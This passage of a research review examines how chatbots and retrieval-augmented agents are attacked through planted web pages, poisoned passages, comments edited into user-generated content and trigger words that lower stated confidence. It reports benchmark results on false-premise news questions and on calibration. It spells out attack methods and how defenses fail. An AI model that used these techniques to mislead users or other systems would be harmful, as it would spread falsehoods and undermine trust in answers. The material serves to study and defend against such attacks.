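Varying the passages made almost no difference to the attack's success without a defense, but it greatly weakened the three defenses that had nearly stopped PoisonedRAG. Two of them, TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG, look for clusters of similar passages. In a further test with a Qwen model, Chen and colleagues removed the limit on how much wording the passages could share. The attack's average success against these two defenses fell from 43.6% to 26.5%, while its success without a defense stayed above 90%. Variety therefore helps the passages get past the filter rather than making them more likely to mislead the model.

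RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG did badly against both attacks, probably because five planted passages could fill all five places. Both defenses offer guarantees only if a limited share of the documents is corrupt. Jiao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In their tests on HotpotQA with Llama 2 13B, ReliabilityRAG lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate from 74% to 18% when three of ten documents were planted, but only from 77% to 48% when five were.

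GuardRAG seems to hold up better, but one of its two tests against adapted attacks was weak. In that test, Jiao and colleagues divided five planted passages into groups of three and two that differed in meaning, and the attack succeeded on only 6% of questions. GuardRAG removes at most one cluster per question, so it should have missed about two of the five passages if the groups had formed separate clusters. It removed 99% of the planted passages, so the groups must have been similar enough to form one cluster. In the other test, the attacker used feedback from GuardRAG itself to choose passages, and the success rate rose to 23%, with accuracy at 64%.

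GuardRAG never removes a cluster of fewer than three documents, so a single planted document can escape it. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector with the opposite weakness. It uses the search scores of the retrieved passages to decide when the system should decline to answer. With one planted passage per question, it intercepted 59 of 60 responses that contained the attacker's answer, but with five it intercepted none.

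## Observations of deployed chatbots

In the experiments with corrupted documents, researchers knew exactly what the model had read. A deployed chatbot, however, combines a search engine's ranking, the company's filters and a model, and outsiders see only the answer and the sources it cites. Even the sources can be hard to identify. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on news questions in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* and found that the Gemini models gave some sources as redirect links that a program could not trace to the original pages.

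A planted page also has to compete with other web pages for a place in the search results. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tests models that run their own web searches, but it assumes that the search engine returns at least one of the attacker's pages for every targeted search. A real search engine may not do this.

Companies also change their products without notice. Between August 2024 and August 2025, they gave chatbots web access and made them decline fewer prompts, which made the chatbots more useful but also led them to spread more misinformation, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Suzgun and colleagues warn that a company can change a model's weights, search index or filters without changing the model's name. Someone who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different system.

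### Questions about the day's news

Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots from February 9 to 22, 2026. Every day they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC News services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. From each day's articles, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 five-option questions per service about details such as a date, a figure or a quotation. All six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions, giving 12,600 answers. The researchers used the companies' programming interfaces with the companies' own web search turned on, so the consumer apps might behave somewhat differently.

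| Model | All six services | US and Canada | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

The answer options made the questions easier. On one day in April, the chatbots answered the same questions with and without options, and accuracy fell from 87% to about 70% without them. Turning off web search had a larger effect, lowering accuracy on the US and Canada questions by 31 to 46 percentage points.

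Nobody altered these questions, so the wrong answers measure ordinary error. Three judge models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 39%, the search failed to find relevant material, and in another 33% it found a page on the right topic that gave different details. For example, the BBC reported that the Canadian series *Heated Rivalry* cost less than C$5m (US$3.6m) per episode. Claude found two sources that agreed with the BBC and one that gave "$3.6 million", and it chose the option C$3.6m.

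As far as anyone knows, that page wasn't written to deceive, but Claude's answer would have looked the same if an attacker had written the page. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many attacks occur by counting the answers that rely on bad pages. Some of the errors are also debatable. For example, Grok 4 averaged the ratings of every season of *Dawson's Creek* and answered that the show had five million viewers, but the BBC article said about six million.

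### News questions with a false detail

On four of the days, the researchers also altered US and Canada questions so that each contained a false detail, such as the wrong person or an incorrect timeline. They left out GPT-4o-mini because its accuracy was already low, and Gemini 3 Flash because it had written the altered questions. The other four models answered 100 altered questions each.

One question stated that all nine people missing after an avalanche near Lake Tahoe had been found dead, then asked who the six survivors were. One answer option matched the article's description of the nine victims. The altered questions also had a sixth option, which was "insufficient information to answer" for this question and "none of the above" for another.

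Suzgun and colleagues define a correct response in two ways. In one part of the paper, a response is correct if the model either rejects the false premise or recovers the true facts. Elsewhere, accuracy is the share of questions on which the model abstained, and in the printed examples the sixth option appears to be the only correct choice. They also recorded separately whether the model's reasoning flagged or corrected the false detail.

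| Model | Accuracy, normal questions | Accuracy, altered questions | False detail flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88–96% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 19% | 36% |

Gemini 3 Pro flagged the most false details but came second in accuracy. It must have flagged the false detail and still chosen a wrong option on at least 25 questions, and Claude on at least 32. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this to models failing to recover the right answer after noticing the problem. But if abstaining is the only correct response, a model also fails when it points out the mistake and then answers the question the user probably meant to ask, even though a user who read the explanation would have been warned.

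Grok 4 had the opposite pattern, giving at least 11 correct answers without flagging anything. The researchers think that its search often found the correct facts even though the model didn't detect the false premise. But a model could also choose the sixth option, "insufficient information", because its search found no support for the other five, without identifying what was wrong with the question.

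The paper also says that GPT-5 accepted fabricated facts 64% of the time. This is the share of questions on which it didn't flag the false detail, so silence counts as acceptance, as it does under the strictest rule for scoring false premises. Some of those responses may still have had the correct final answer. But GPT-5 answered only 19 of the 100 questions correctly, so it gave a wrong answer without warning on at least 45.

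Not all of these answers were plainly false. One altered question asked for the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr., with the false premise that he had died at 84. It was his father, the civil rights leader, who had died. GPT-5 correctly gave the son's birth name, Jesse Louis Jackson Jr., but didn't mention that he was alive.

GPT-5's accuracy on the altered questions ranged from 12% to 28% over the four days, or from three to seven correct answers out of 25. The standard deviation was 5.9 points, and chance alone would produce about 7.8, so there is no sign that its accuracy varied by more than chance. There is no sign of this on normal questions either, where its daily accuracy over the two weeks had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, which is what chance would produce with 150 questions a day.

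The drop in accuracy is far too large to be chance, but the false details may not account for all of it. The altered questions had a sixth option, for abstaining, that the normal questions lacked, so the models faced a different task as well as a false premise. Adding that option to the normal questions would be a fairer control. It would also show whether Grok 4 abstains too often, since a model that always abstained would apparently get a perfect score on the altered questions.

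Suzgun and colleagues call these results suggestive and do not treat them as a measure of everyday use, partly because the altered questions were all in English.

### A planted page about hot dogs

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested an attack on the live web. He spent about 20 minutes writing an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", with results from an imaginary championship in South Dakota, according to The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026). He published it on his personal website. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Gemini were repeating it as fact, though Claude reportedly was not. Landymore reported in *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* that Germain said he had also fooled Google's AI search tools. On February 24, The Donut wrote that the trick still worked on AI Overviews,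 the summaries Google shows above its search results.

It is unusually clear that the planted text caused these wrong answers, because the championship never happened and the chatbots could hardly have learned about it anywhere else. In most other observations of deployed chatbots, the model might have made the same mistake without the planted text.

But the lack of other sources also makes the demonstration a poor guide to how often such attacks work. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that search interest in the topic is flat, so Germain's page had almost no competition. A false page about a common medicine would have to outrank many accurate ones, and the model would probably read some of those too. Even if Germain had picked his topic at random, one success in one attempt would be compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 100%.

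The demonstration shows that an ordinary person can change what major chatbots tell other users within a day and at little cost. Hot dogs are a harmless subject, but there are also few web pages about most small businesses and private individuals, so an attacker may be able to change chatbots' answers about them nearly as easily.

Claude's success is also hard to interpret, because it may have read the page and rejected it, or its search may never have found it. Chatbots draw on different parts of the web. In the news study, for example, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude never did, possibly because the BBC restricts automated access to its site.

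### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests leading chatbots on ten false claims that are spreading online. It writes three prompts for each claim (Euronews, 2025). A neutral prompt asks about the claim, a leading prompt assumes that it is true, and a malicious prompt tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Testing 11 chatbots produces 330 responses.

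In June 2025, Talbot and Olson counted 94 chatbot responses that repeated a falsehood (28%), 38 that gave no answer and 198 that debunked it (*AI False Claims Monitor*, 2025). The share that repeated a falsehood was 20% in July (NewsGuard, *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025) and 35% in August, compared with 18% a year earlier (NewsGuard, *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025). The August audit covered ten chatbots.

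The newest audit, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) for May, covers 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its public page doesn't include a failure rate, and readers must submit their details to get the report. NewsGuard reported a failure rate of more than 28% for January 2026.

These figures combine three different problems. Neutral prompts are the most like an ordinary user's questions, so failures on them may reflect false pages that the chatbot found. Leading prompts test how the chatbot handles a false premise. Malicious prompts test whether it will help someone who wants to spread a falsehood, and that person isn't misled by the result. The published averages don't separate the three. In August 2025, the overall failure rate of 35% could have meant a rate on neutral and leading prompts as low as 2.5%, if the chatbots failed on every malicious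 prompt, or as high as 52.5%, if they failed on none.

*Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), NewsGuard's audit of voice assistants, found that ChatGPT Voice produced false claims 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50% of the time when prompted to do so, while Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time. These rates measure how easily someone could use the assistants to make false audio clips, not how often the assistants mislead people who ask honest questions.

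Ten claims are also a small sample, even with 330 responses, if chatbots tend to fail on the same ones. If the failure rate varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average over ten claims has a standard error of about 6 points, and the difference between two audits with separate sets of claims has a standard error of about 9 points. The rise from 20% in July 2025 to 35% in August could therefore be due to harder claims in the August audit.

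Comparisons between individual chatbots are weak because they are based on only 30 responses per chatbot. In August 2025, according to The Decoder, Claude had an error rate of 10% (three errors) and Gemini had an error rate of 16.67% (five errors).

NewsGuard tests chatbots on falsehoods that are already circulating, including some from organized campaigns. In August 2025, for example, one neutral question was about a claim by the Russian operation Storm-1516 that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The audits can show whether chatbots resist such campaigns, but a 35% failure rate on these claims doesn't mean that 35% of chatbot answers about the news are false. The audits also include no true claims for comparison.

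NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. Its press release for the August 2025 audit promotes the company's red-teaming service, in which people probe a model for failures (NewsGuard, 2025). This gives the company a reason to emphasize high failure rates, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. Independent researchers can't easily check the averages without the underlying prompts and responses.

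A later test had a more favorable result. NewsGuard's researchers helped write 30 questions for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026), covering false narratives from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but readers seemed to need more caution with the AI summaries above search results, depending on the product. The chatbots may have improved, or questions about propaganda may be easier to handle than prompts designed to get around safeguards.

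### Comments on pages that AI search reads

Attackers can add text to existing pages as well as plant new ones, because many websites let anyone contribute. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), a Cornell Tech study, examines this risk for deep-research agents, which run many web searches for one question and write a report with citations. An attacker can't predict those searches, but the researchers found that the same Reddit threads, videos and other user-generated pages kept appearing in the results.

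Researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as canceling a subscription or finding a restaurant, through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. User-written pages made up 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved. For each topic and system, they chose the user-written page that appeared most often and added about 13 words promoting something that didn't exist. In one case, a sentence attached to a Reddit result led Co-STORM to recommend an imaginary Mexican restaurant in Austin.

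No one posted anything on the live web. The researchers intercepted the search results and added the text before the agent read them.

| System | Edited page retrieved | Invented item named, all reports | Invented item named, if page retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The attack succeeded in 22% to 37% of all generated reports. Among reports for which the agent retrieved the edited page, 38% to 51% cited the attacker's text, although the abstract presents this range as the rate for all reports. No report named the invented item when the agent had not retrieved the page, so the edits caused these errors.

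The attack's success also depended on the topic. When the systems retrieved the edited page, a fake roadside assistance service was named in 67% of Co-STORM's reports and 100% of STORM's, but a fake cryptocurrency was named in 30% of Co-STORM's reports and none of STORM's.

The simulation makes parts of the attack easier than in reality. The main test puts the added words directly in a search result's short preview, but a real search engine might take the preview from another part of the page. The researchers also selected the pages by observing the agents' searches, and they did not test whether moderators would delete the comments. In another test, they added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, using three threads per topic. The invented item appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports, so the attack doesn't depend entirely on the preview. All three systems wrote their reports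 with GPT-4o-mini, an outdated model, and newer models may be less likely to repeat the invented item.

Zhang and colleagues counted how often two commercial systems cited user-written pages. They did not attack the systems because that would have required publishing false text on the web, which they considered unethical. User-written pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations and 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's 748. Gemini therefore seems more exposed to false text on such pages, though a citation count can't show whether it would repeat a false comment. OpenAI's system may also have read such pages without citing them.

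Refusing to use any user-written pages would stop this attack. In Co-STORM, excluding these pages lowered the average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues argue that their scores don't capture the value of first-hand advice, which is plausible for questions about restaurants but hard to confirm from this experiment.

After an early version of the paper became public, several online communities reported that people were already posting text to manipulate AI answers. Moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements changed their rules in response. The researchers then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements, most of which lack approval from the US drug regulator. Co-STORM retrieved the false text for 21.5% of the questions and named a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. The wider range of questions probably explains the lower rate,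 because one page is less likely to appear in many searches.

### How often attacks reach users

The share of all answers that planted web text makes wrong depends on retrieval and adoption, as in the laboratory, and also on whether anyone has targeted the topic:

$$P(\text{induced error}) = P(\text{topic targeted}) \times P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{adopted})$$

The Cornell simulation estimates the last two for topics the researchers chose, and their product is roughly 30%. Nobody outside the companies has a good estimate of the first. If attackers had targeted one question in 1,000, about 0.03% of answers would be wrong because of them. Ordinary error would be far more common, since even Gemini 3 Flash missed 4.4% of the BBC questions. Attackers would need to target about 15% of all questions to cause that many errors. But on a targeted topic, planted text could easily cause more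 errors than the model makes on its own.

Each kind of observation provides a different part of this estimate. An audit uses a known number of prompts, so it can measure a failure rate, but only for the claims and wordings that the auditors chose. Germain's demonstration shows that all the steps of an attack can succeed on a real product, which a simulation can't prove, but it provides no rate. Reports from moderators show that people attempt such attacks, but not how many attempts reached a chatbot or how many users saw the results.

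Counting incidents also requires deciding what counts as an attack. Companies already edit web pages so that chatbots will mention their products, a practice called generative engine optimization. *GEOHunter* (2026) maps one network that does this. Some of the edited text is ordinary advertising, and some is false. Harm can also be unintended, as when Google's AI Overviews recommended putting glue in pizza sauce because of an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

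A better estimate would require taking a random sample of real questions and checking the pages that the chatbot read for each one for planted text. Only the companies that run the chatbots have records of those questions and pages. Checkers would still miss some of the false text. Zhang and colleagues cite an editor on Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went unnoticed for more than a decade.

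## Measurements of confidence under attack

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a sign of doubt, because the user then has a reason to check it. Companies can also use confidence figures to decide which answers a person should review. An attack can make both uses unreliable by causing wrong answers without changing the confidence, or by changing only the confidence.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each at 90% confidence, and 88 are right. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) and Brier score for that model and for three possible results of an attack.

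| Condition | Right answers | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88 | 90% | 0.02 | 0.106 |
| Accuracy falls | 60 | 90% | 0.30 | 0.330 |
| Confidence falls | 88 | 60% | 0.28 | 0.184 |
| Both fall | 60 | 60% | 0 | 0.240 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is almost the same whether accuracy or confidence falls, but the consequences are very different. A company that accepts every answer with at least 80% confidence would accept 40 wrong answers out of 100, instead of 12, if accuracy fell. If confidence fell below 80% instead, the company would accept no answers, and someone would have to review all 100 to find the 12 errors. ECE ignores the direction of the gap, so a paper should also report whether confidence was too high or too low. If accuracy and confidence both fall to 60%, calibration is perfect even though 40 answers are wrong.

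Average confidence alone can also mislead. If the model gave 40% confidence to its 60 right answers and 90% to its 40 wrong ones, its average confidence would be 60%, the same as its accuracy, but its ECE would be 0.72.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

Verbal confidence is part of the model's answer, so text that changes the answer can also change the stated confidence. Even without an attack, stated confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' stated scores cluster near the top of the range regardless of how well the models perform. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of detecting hallucinations on 17 datasets and found that the usefulness of self-reported confidence varied strongly between settings.

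The model computes token probabilities, which measure how likely it is to write an answer given everything in its input. Many commercial services don't reveal them. If a web page in the input names Sydney as the capital of Australia, "Sydney" becomes a more likely answer, but its high probability isn't evidence that the page is true. Training can also distort these probabilities. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that a common form of reinforcement learning pushes models toward overconfidence when they reason before deciding, even without an attacker.

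Measuring confidence by the agreement among repeated samples requires only the text of the answers. This method detects errors that vary from sample to sample, such as the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. But every sample has the same input, so a false statement in the input can push them all toward the same wrong answer.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is a common measure of agreement. A researcher samples N answers and sorts them into K groups by meaning, so that "Sydney" and "It's Sydney" count as the same answer. If group k contains n_k answers, its share is p_k = n_k/N, and

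$$SE = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Suppose a model answers the capital question ten times, giving Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. With natural logarithms, semantic entropy is 0.90. If an attack makes the model answer Sydney all ten times, semantic entropy falls to zero, because the only group has a share of 1 and log 1 = 0. Ten correct answers would also give zero, so the model would look more reliable under attack than before.

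A weaker attack can raise semantic entropy more than a stronger one. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers Canberra 95% of the time and Sydney 5% of the time, its semantic entropy is 0.20. An attack that makes the split even raises it to 0.69, but one that makes 95% of the answers Sydney leaves it at 0.20. Semantic entropy is therefore more likely to reveal an attack that changes about half the answers than one that changes nearly all of them.

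Repeated samples often agree on a wrong answer even without an attack. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from four models, including GPT-5.4, usually ten per question. Among the questions that drew hallucinations, the share on which all the samples were grouped as the same answer ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on a set of financial summaries.

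The grouping method probably accounts for part of the 99%. A program grouped answers by the similarity of their numerical representations, and two long summaries can have similar representations even if they give different figures. On GPT-5.4's financial summaries, a variant that keeps degrees of similarity instead of forming groups gave a hallucinated summary a higher uncertainty score than a correct one about 75% of the time. Standard semantic entropy did so 49% of the time, where 50% is chance. The variant can detect disagreement that grouping hides, but it can't help when the samples agree.

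### False comments on web pages

In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured calibration error on clean and attacked versions of the same tasks. They tested four decision models, which choose from a list of actions and return a probability for each without writing a reasoning trace. Developers use such models to operate web browsers quickly.

The researchers created 1,440 arithmetic tasks, each on a simulated web page with the relevant numbers, a comment from an outsider and two to four answer buttons. In one task, the model had to click True if A was greater than B, and the page gave A as 2 and B as 3. Only the comment changed between versions of a task. In one attacked version of this task, the comment claimed that someone had verified the result as true. In another, it claimed that A stood for −2 and B for −3.

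Each cell in the table gives accuracy, average confidence and ECE. Confidence is the probability of the chosen action.

| Model | Clean | False result | False interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 95% / 93% / 0.02 | 37% / 83% / 0.47 | 37% / 76% / 0.41 |
| Jev 1.14 | 96% / 95% / 0.02 | 80% / 86% / 0.07 | 27% / 80% / 0.53 |
| Luna Decisions | 79% / 77% / 0.03 | 34% / 79% / 0.46 | 45% / 55% / 0.12 |
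| Microsoft Decision-1 | 94% / 90% / 0.03 | 43% / 89% / 0.47 | 40% / 79% / 0.39 |

In most cases, accuracy fell much further than confidence. When the comment stated a false result, the accuracy of OpenAI's Luna Decisions fell by 45 points while its confidence rose slightly. The false interpretation lowered the model's confidence by 22 points, which kept its expected calibration error (ECE) fairly low at 0.12 even though it got more than half of the tasks wrong.

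Rejecting answers with confidence below 80% would not have stopped most of the errors. Jev 1.13 answered 1,365 tasks correctly on clean pages, and the false result made 838 of those answers wrong. Its confidence in the wrong answer was at least 80% in 631 of the 838 (75%). Across the four models and two kinds of comment, the attacks lowered the probability of the correct action in 87% to 99% of the tasks that a model had initially answered correctly, including tasks where its answer stayed right.

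The abstract gives an attack success rate of 81%, but this counts a task as a success if either comment worked. On average, the false results succeeded on 50% of tasks and the false interpretations on 57.5%.

The false results worked better on hard tasks, where the model couldn't easily check the sum, while the false interpretations worked better on easy ones. Li and colleagues explain that a model which accepts −2 and −3 as the values can do the arithmetic correctly and still choose the wrong button. Its high confidence may then be justified for the arithmetic but not for its reading of the page. It's debatable whether accepting those values is always an error, because web pages sometimes define their symbols in a note. The tasks have no version with a true comment in the same wording, which would show how much the models rely on such comments in general.

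Jev's developer trained it to give calibrated probabilities. Such training can work well on ordinary questions. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that most of a model's errors came with low confidence after calibration training. Jev's low ECE on clean pages fits that result, but Jev was no longer well calibrated on pages with the false comments. The effect also depends on the kind of attack. *JevAdvBench* (2026) found that changes to the form of a text, as opposed to false claims, barely affect Jev.

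Li and colleagues also compared Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, a general model built on the same base, on 48 of the tasks, with an instruction to treat outside comments cautiously. GPT-6 Luna, using fewer than 30 reasoning tokens on average, answered 96% of the attacked versions correctly, compared with 39% for Luna Decisions. The attack success rate was 51% for Luna Decisions, 20% for GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off and 4% with a little reasoning. The researchers credit the reasoning, but about two-thirds of the drop came from switching to the general model.

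### News articles in another style

Rewriting an article can also lower accuracy more than confidence. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, asked three models with seven or eight billion parameters whether news articles were real or fake. They used existing test sets in which GPT-3.5 had rewritten fake stories in the style of respected newspapers and broadcasters, and real stories in the style of tabloids. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its answer token.

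Across three datasets, the rewriting raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.23 to 0.35. For Llama 3 8B on the dataset where it was best calibrated, accuracy fell from 87% to an average of 49%, and ECE rose from 0.016 to 0.335. These figures suggest that average confidence under attack was about 82%, a few points lower than before. Singh and colleagues describe the models as remaining "just as confident", which is a slight overstatement in this case.

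In another set of rewrites, ECE changed by between −0.03 and +0.10 when GPT-3.5 rewrote articles in a neutral or objective tone, but rose by 0.22 to 0.40 when the tone was sensational or emotional. Rewriting by itself therefore does little harm, and the tone must be largely responsible for the larger increases. But sensational text might make the models worse at any task, not just at judging truth. Singh and colleagues suggest testing this by asking the models to identify the topic of the same rewritten articles. GPT-3.5 may also have changed some facts along with the style. All three tested models are now outdated.

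### Attacks on verbal confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the confidence figure directly. Their search programs altered a text x to make the model's stated confidence C as low as possible while keeping the altered text similar to the original:

$$\min_{\hat{x}} \; C(\hat{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{sim}(x,\hat{x}) > 0.8$$

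The attack programs needed only the model's written responses, because the confidence stated there showed whether each change to the input had helped. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* similarly warns that attackers could use well-calibrated confidence scores to find where a model is most vulnerable.

Some of the programs replaced words with synonyms, added typos, or swapped and deleted words. Others searched for a string of trigger words to add to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The researchers also attacked the example answer that showed the model how to respond.

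The researchers asked the models for their confidence in four ways. In the first, the model gave an answer and a percentage directly. In the second, it reasoned step by step before giving both. In the third, it gave a percentage for each step, and the researchers combined them. In the fourth, it reasoned and answered three times, and the researchers took the most common answer and averaged the percentages. They used 200 questions each from MedMCQA (medical entrance exams), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several facts). The main tests used Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5.

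The table shows the TruthfulQA results for the program that replaced, swapped or deleted words in the question. The number of initially correct answers is calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Model | How it gave confidence | Confidence, clean | Confidence, attacked | Initially right | Right answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Directly | 87.1% | 83.1% | 126 | 57.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | After reasoning | 86.7% | 82.6% | 7 | 85.7% |
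| Llama 3 8B | For each step | 61.0% | 49.8% | 91 | 42.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Average of three | 87.8% | 77.0% | about 28 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | Directly | 94.1% | 93.4% | 125 | 21.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | After reasoning | 92.2% | 90.1% | 126 | 19.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | For each step | 68.8% | 58.7% | 135 | 28.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Average of three | 93.2% | 89.7% | 123 | 22.0% |

According to the paper's introduction, the attacks changed up to 100% of the initially right answers. In the table, that figure comes from a setting in which Llama got only about 28 of 200 four-option questions right, fewer than the 50 or so expected from random guessing. When Llama reasoned and answered once, it got only 7 right, compared with 126 when it answered directly. The program that extracted the answers probably misread many of them, which makes the 100% figure unreliable. GPT-3.5's results look more reliable, and the attack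 changed between 19% and 28% of its right answers.

Across both models and all three question sets, this attack lowered average confidence by 7.6 points. It changed 42% of the right answers and 74% of the wrong ones. Each search stopped once the answer changed, so the final confidence figure often belongs to a different answer than the original figure does. The experiment had no control with as many harmless edits, so some answers may have changed just because the program tried many variants. Deleting a word can also change what a question asks, even if a program rates the two versions as similar.

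Average confidence fell most, by 29.5 points (rounded to 30% in the paper's introduction), when the trigger words were in the system prompt and Llama reasoned before answering. Random words related to confidence lowered it by only 1.3 points in the same setting, so the search found more effective words. But when the program couldn't find a confidence figure in a response, it recorded the value for a random guess, such as 25% for four options, so part of the 29.5-point fall may come from unreadable responses. Averaged over all settings, the trigger words lowered Llama's confidence by 10.3 points and GPT-3.5's by 1.6.

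In smaller tests on two stronger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, two of the attacks lowered average confidence by 4.2 to 6.6 points and changed 13% to 27% of the correct answers. These models date from 2024 and are also outdated. There seems to be no direct replication on 2026 models, and the experiments with decision models used probabilities rather than stated confidence.

### Lowered confidence and false assurance

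Attacks that lower confidence harm different people than attacks that produce confident errors. Obadinma and Zhu describe a lawyer who uses a model to find relevant past cases and reads only those it rates with high confidence. Someone who tampers with the database could lower the model's confidence in relevant cases enough that the lawyer misses them. In other settings, the main harm is unnecessary checking. Lower confidence could even improve calibration when a model is overconfident. Llama was right on 63% of the TruthfulQA questions when it answered directly, but it stated an average confidence of 87%.

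False assurance is more dangerous than unwarranted doubt for someone who relies on a single answer. Obadinma and Zhu did not try to raise the models' confidence because it was already so high that it had little room to rise. But an attacker can create false assurance without raising it, by causing the model to give a wrong answer with its usual 90% confidence.

Obadinma and Zhu tested the models on film reviews that other researchers had altered to cause errors, not to change the models' confidence. The alterations lowered accuracy, but average confidence fell by 5% at most. Obadinma and Zhu present this as a sign that verbal confidence is robust, but it also means that a user gets little warning from the stated confidence when answers become less accurate.

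In another test, the researchers removed words from the questions one by one, starting with the most important. The answers changed more and more often, but average confidence stayed within 15% of its original value even when most of the question was gone. A model that understood the question should have become much less confident. Directly telling a model to change its confidence had a far greater effect, causing very large shifts.

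Obadinma and Zhu also tested four defenses against a more natural-sounding version of the trigger words. One paraphrased the prompt, and another, SmoothLLM, made randomly altered copies of it and combined the results. The other two were filters designed to detect suspicious text, and in most cases they let the majority of the attacked prompts through.

Paraphrasing and SmoothLLM did little to restore the original confidence. They also changed the stated confidence on clean prompts, SmoothLLM on 72% to 100% of them and paraphrasing on 34% to 92%, depending on the setting. In one setting, paraphrasing clean prompts raised average confidence by 25 points. But the natural-sounding triggers had lowered Llama's average confidence by only 3.4 points, so the defenses had little to restore. The test is therefore better evidence that these defenses have side effects than that they would fail against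 a strong attack.

### Wrong alternatives in the prompt

Wrong answers in a prompt don't always harm calibration. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked nine models to answer short factual questions and state their confidence. In one version, the models produced the answer themselves. In the other, they chose between the right answer and three plausible wrong ones (distractors) written by GPT-4o-mini.

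| Model | Questions | Accuracy, no list | Accuracy, list | ECE, no list | ECE, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA (hard) | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o | TriviaQA (easier) | 89.7% | 95.6% | 0.071 | 0.083 |
| GPT-4-turbo | TriviaQA (easier) | 90.4% | 95.4% | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Llama 3 8B | SimpleQA (hard) | 4.8% | 44.0% | 0.810 | 0.361 |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA (easier) | 67.4% | 78.9% | 0.221 | 0.113 |

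The idea came from psychology, where people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Llama's calibration, however, seems to have improved mostly because its accuracy rose toward a confidence level that hardly changed. Its accuracy on SimpleQA rose by 39 points with the list, partly because the list contained the right answer and even a random choice would be right a quarter of the time. If Llama was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell only from about 86% to 80%.

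On TriviaQA, the list of answer options slightly increased ECE for GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo. Chhikara suggests that seeing the options made the models too confident on easy questions. Overconfidence can't fully explain GPT-4o's ECE of 0.083, because the model answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, which limits the contribution of overconfidence to at most about 0.044. The rest must come from underconfidence.

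The distractors did cause some errors. On SimpleQA, the list corrected 1,569 of GPT-4o's wrong answers and made 137 right answers wrong. Smaller models had fewer corrections per new error on the easier questions. With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the list corrected 119 answers and made 57 right answers wrong.

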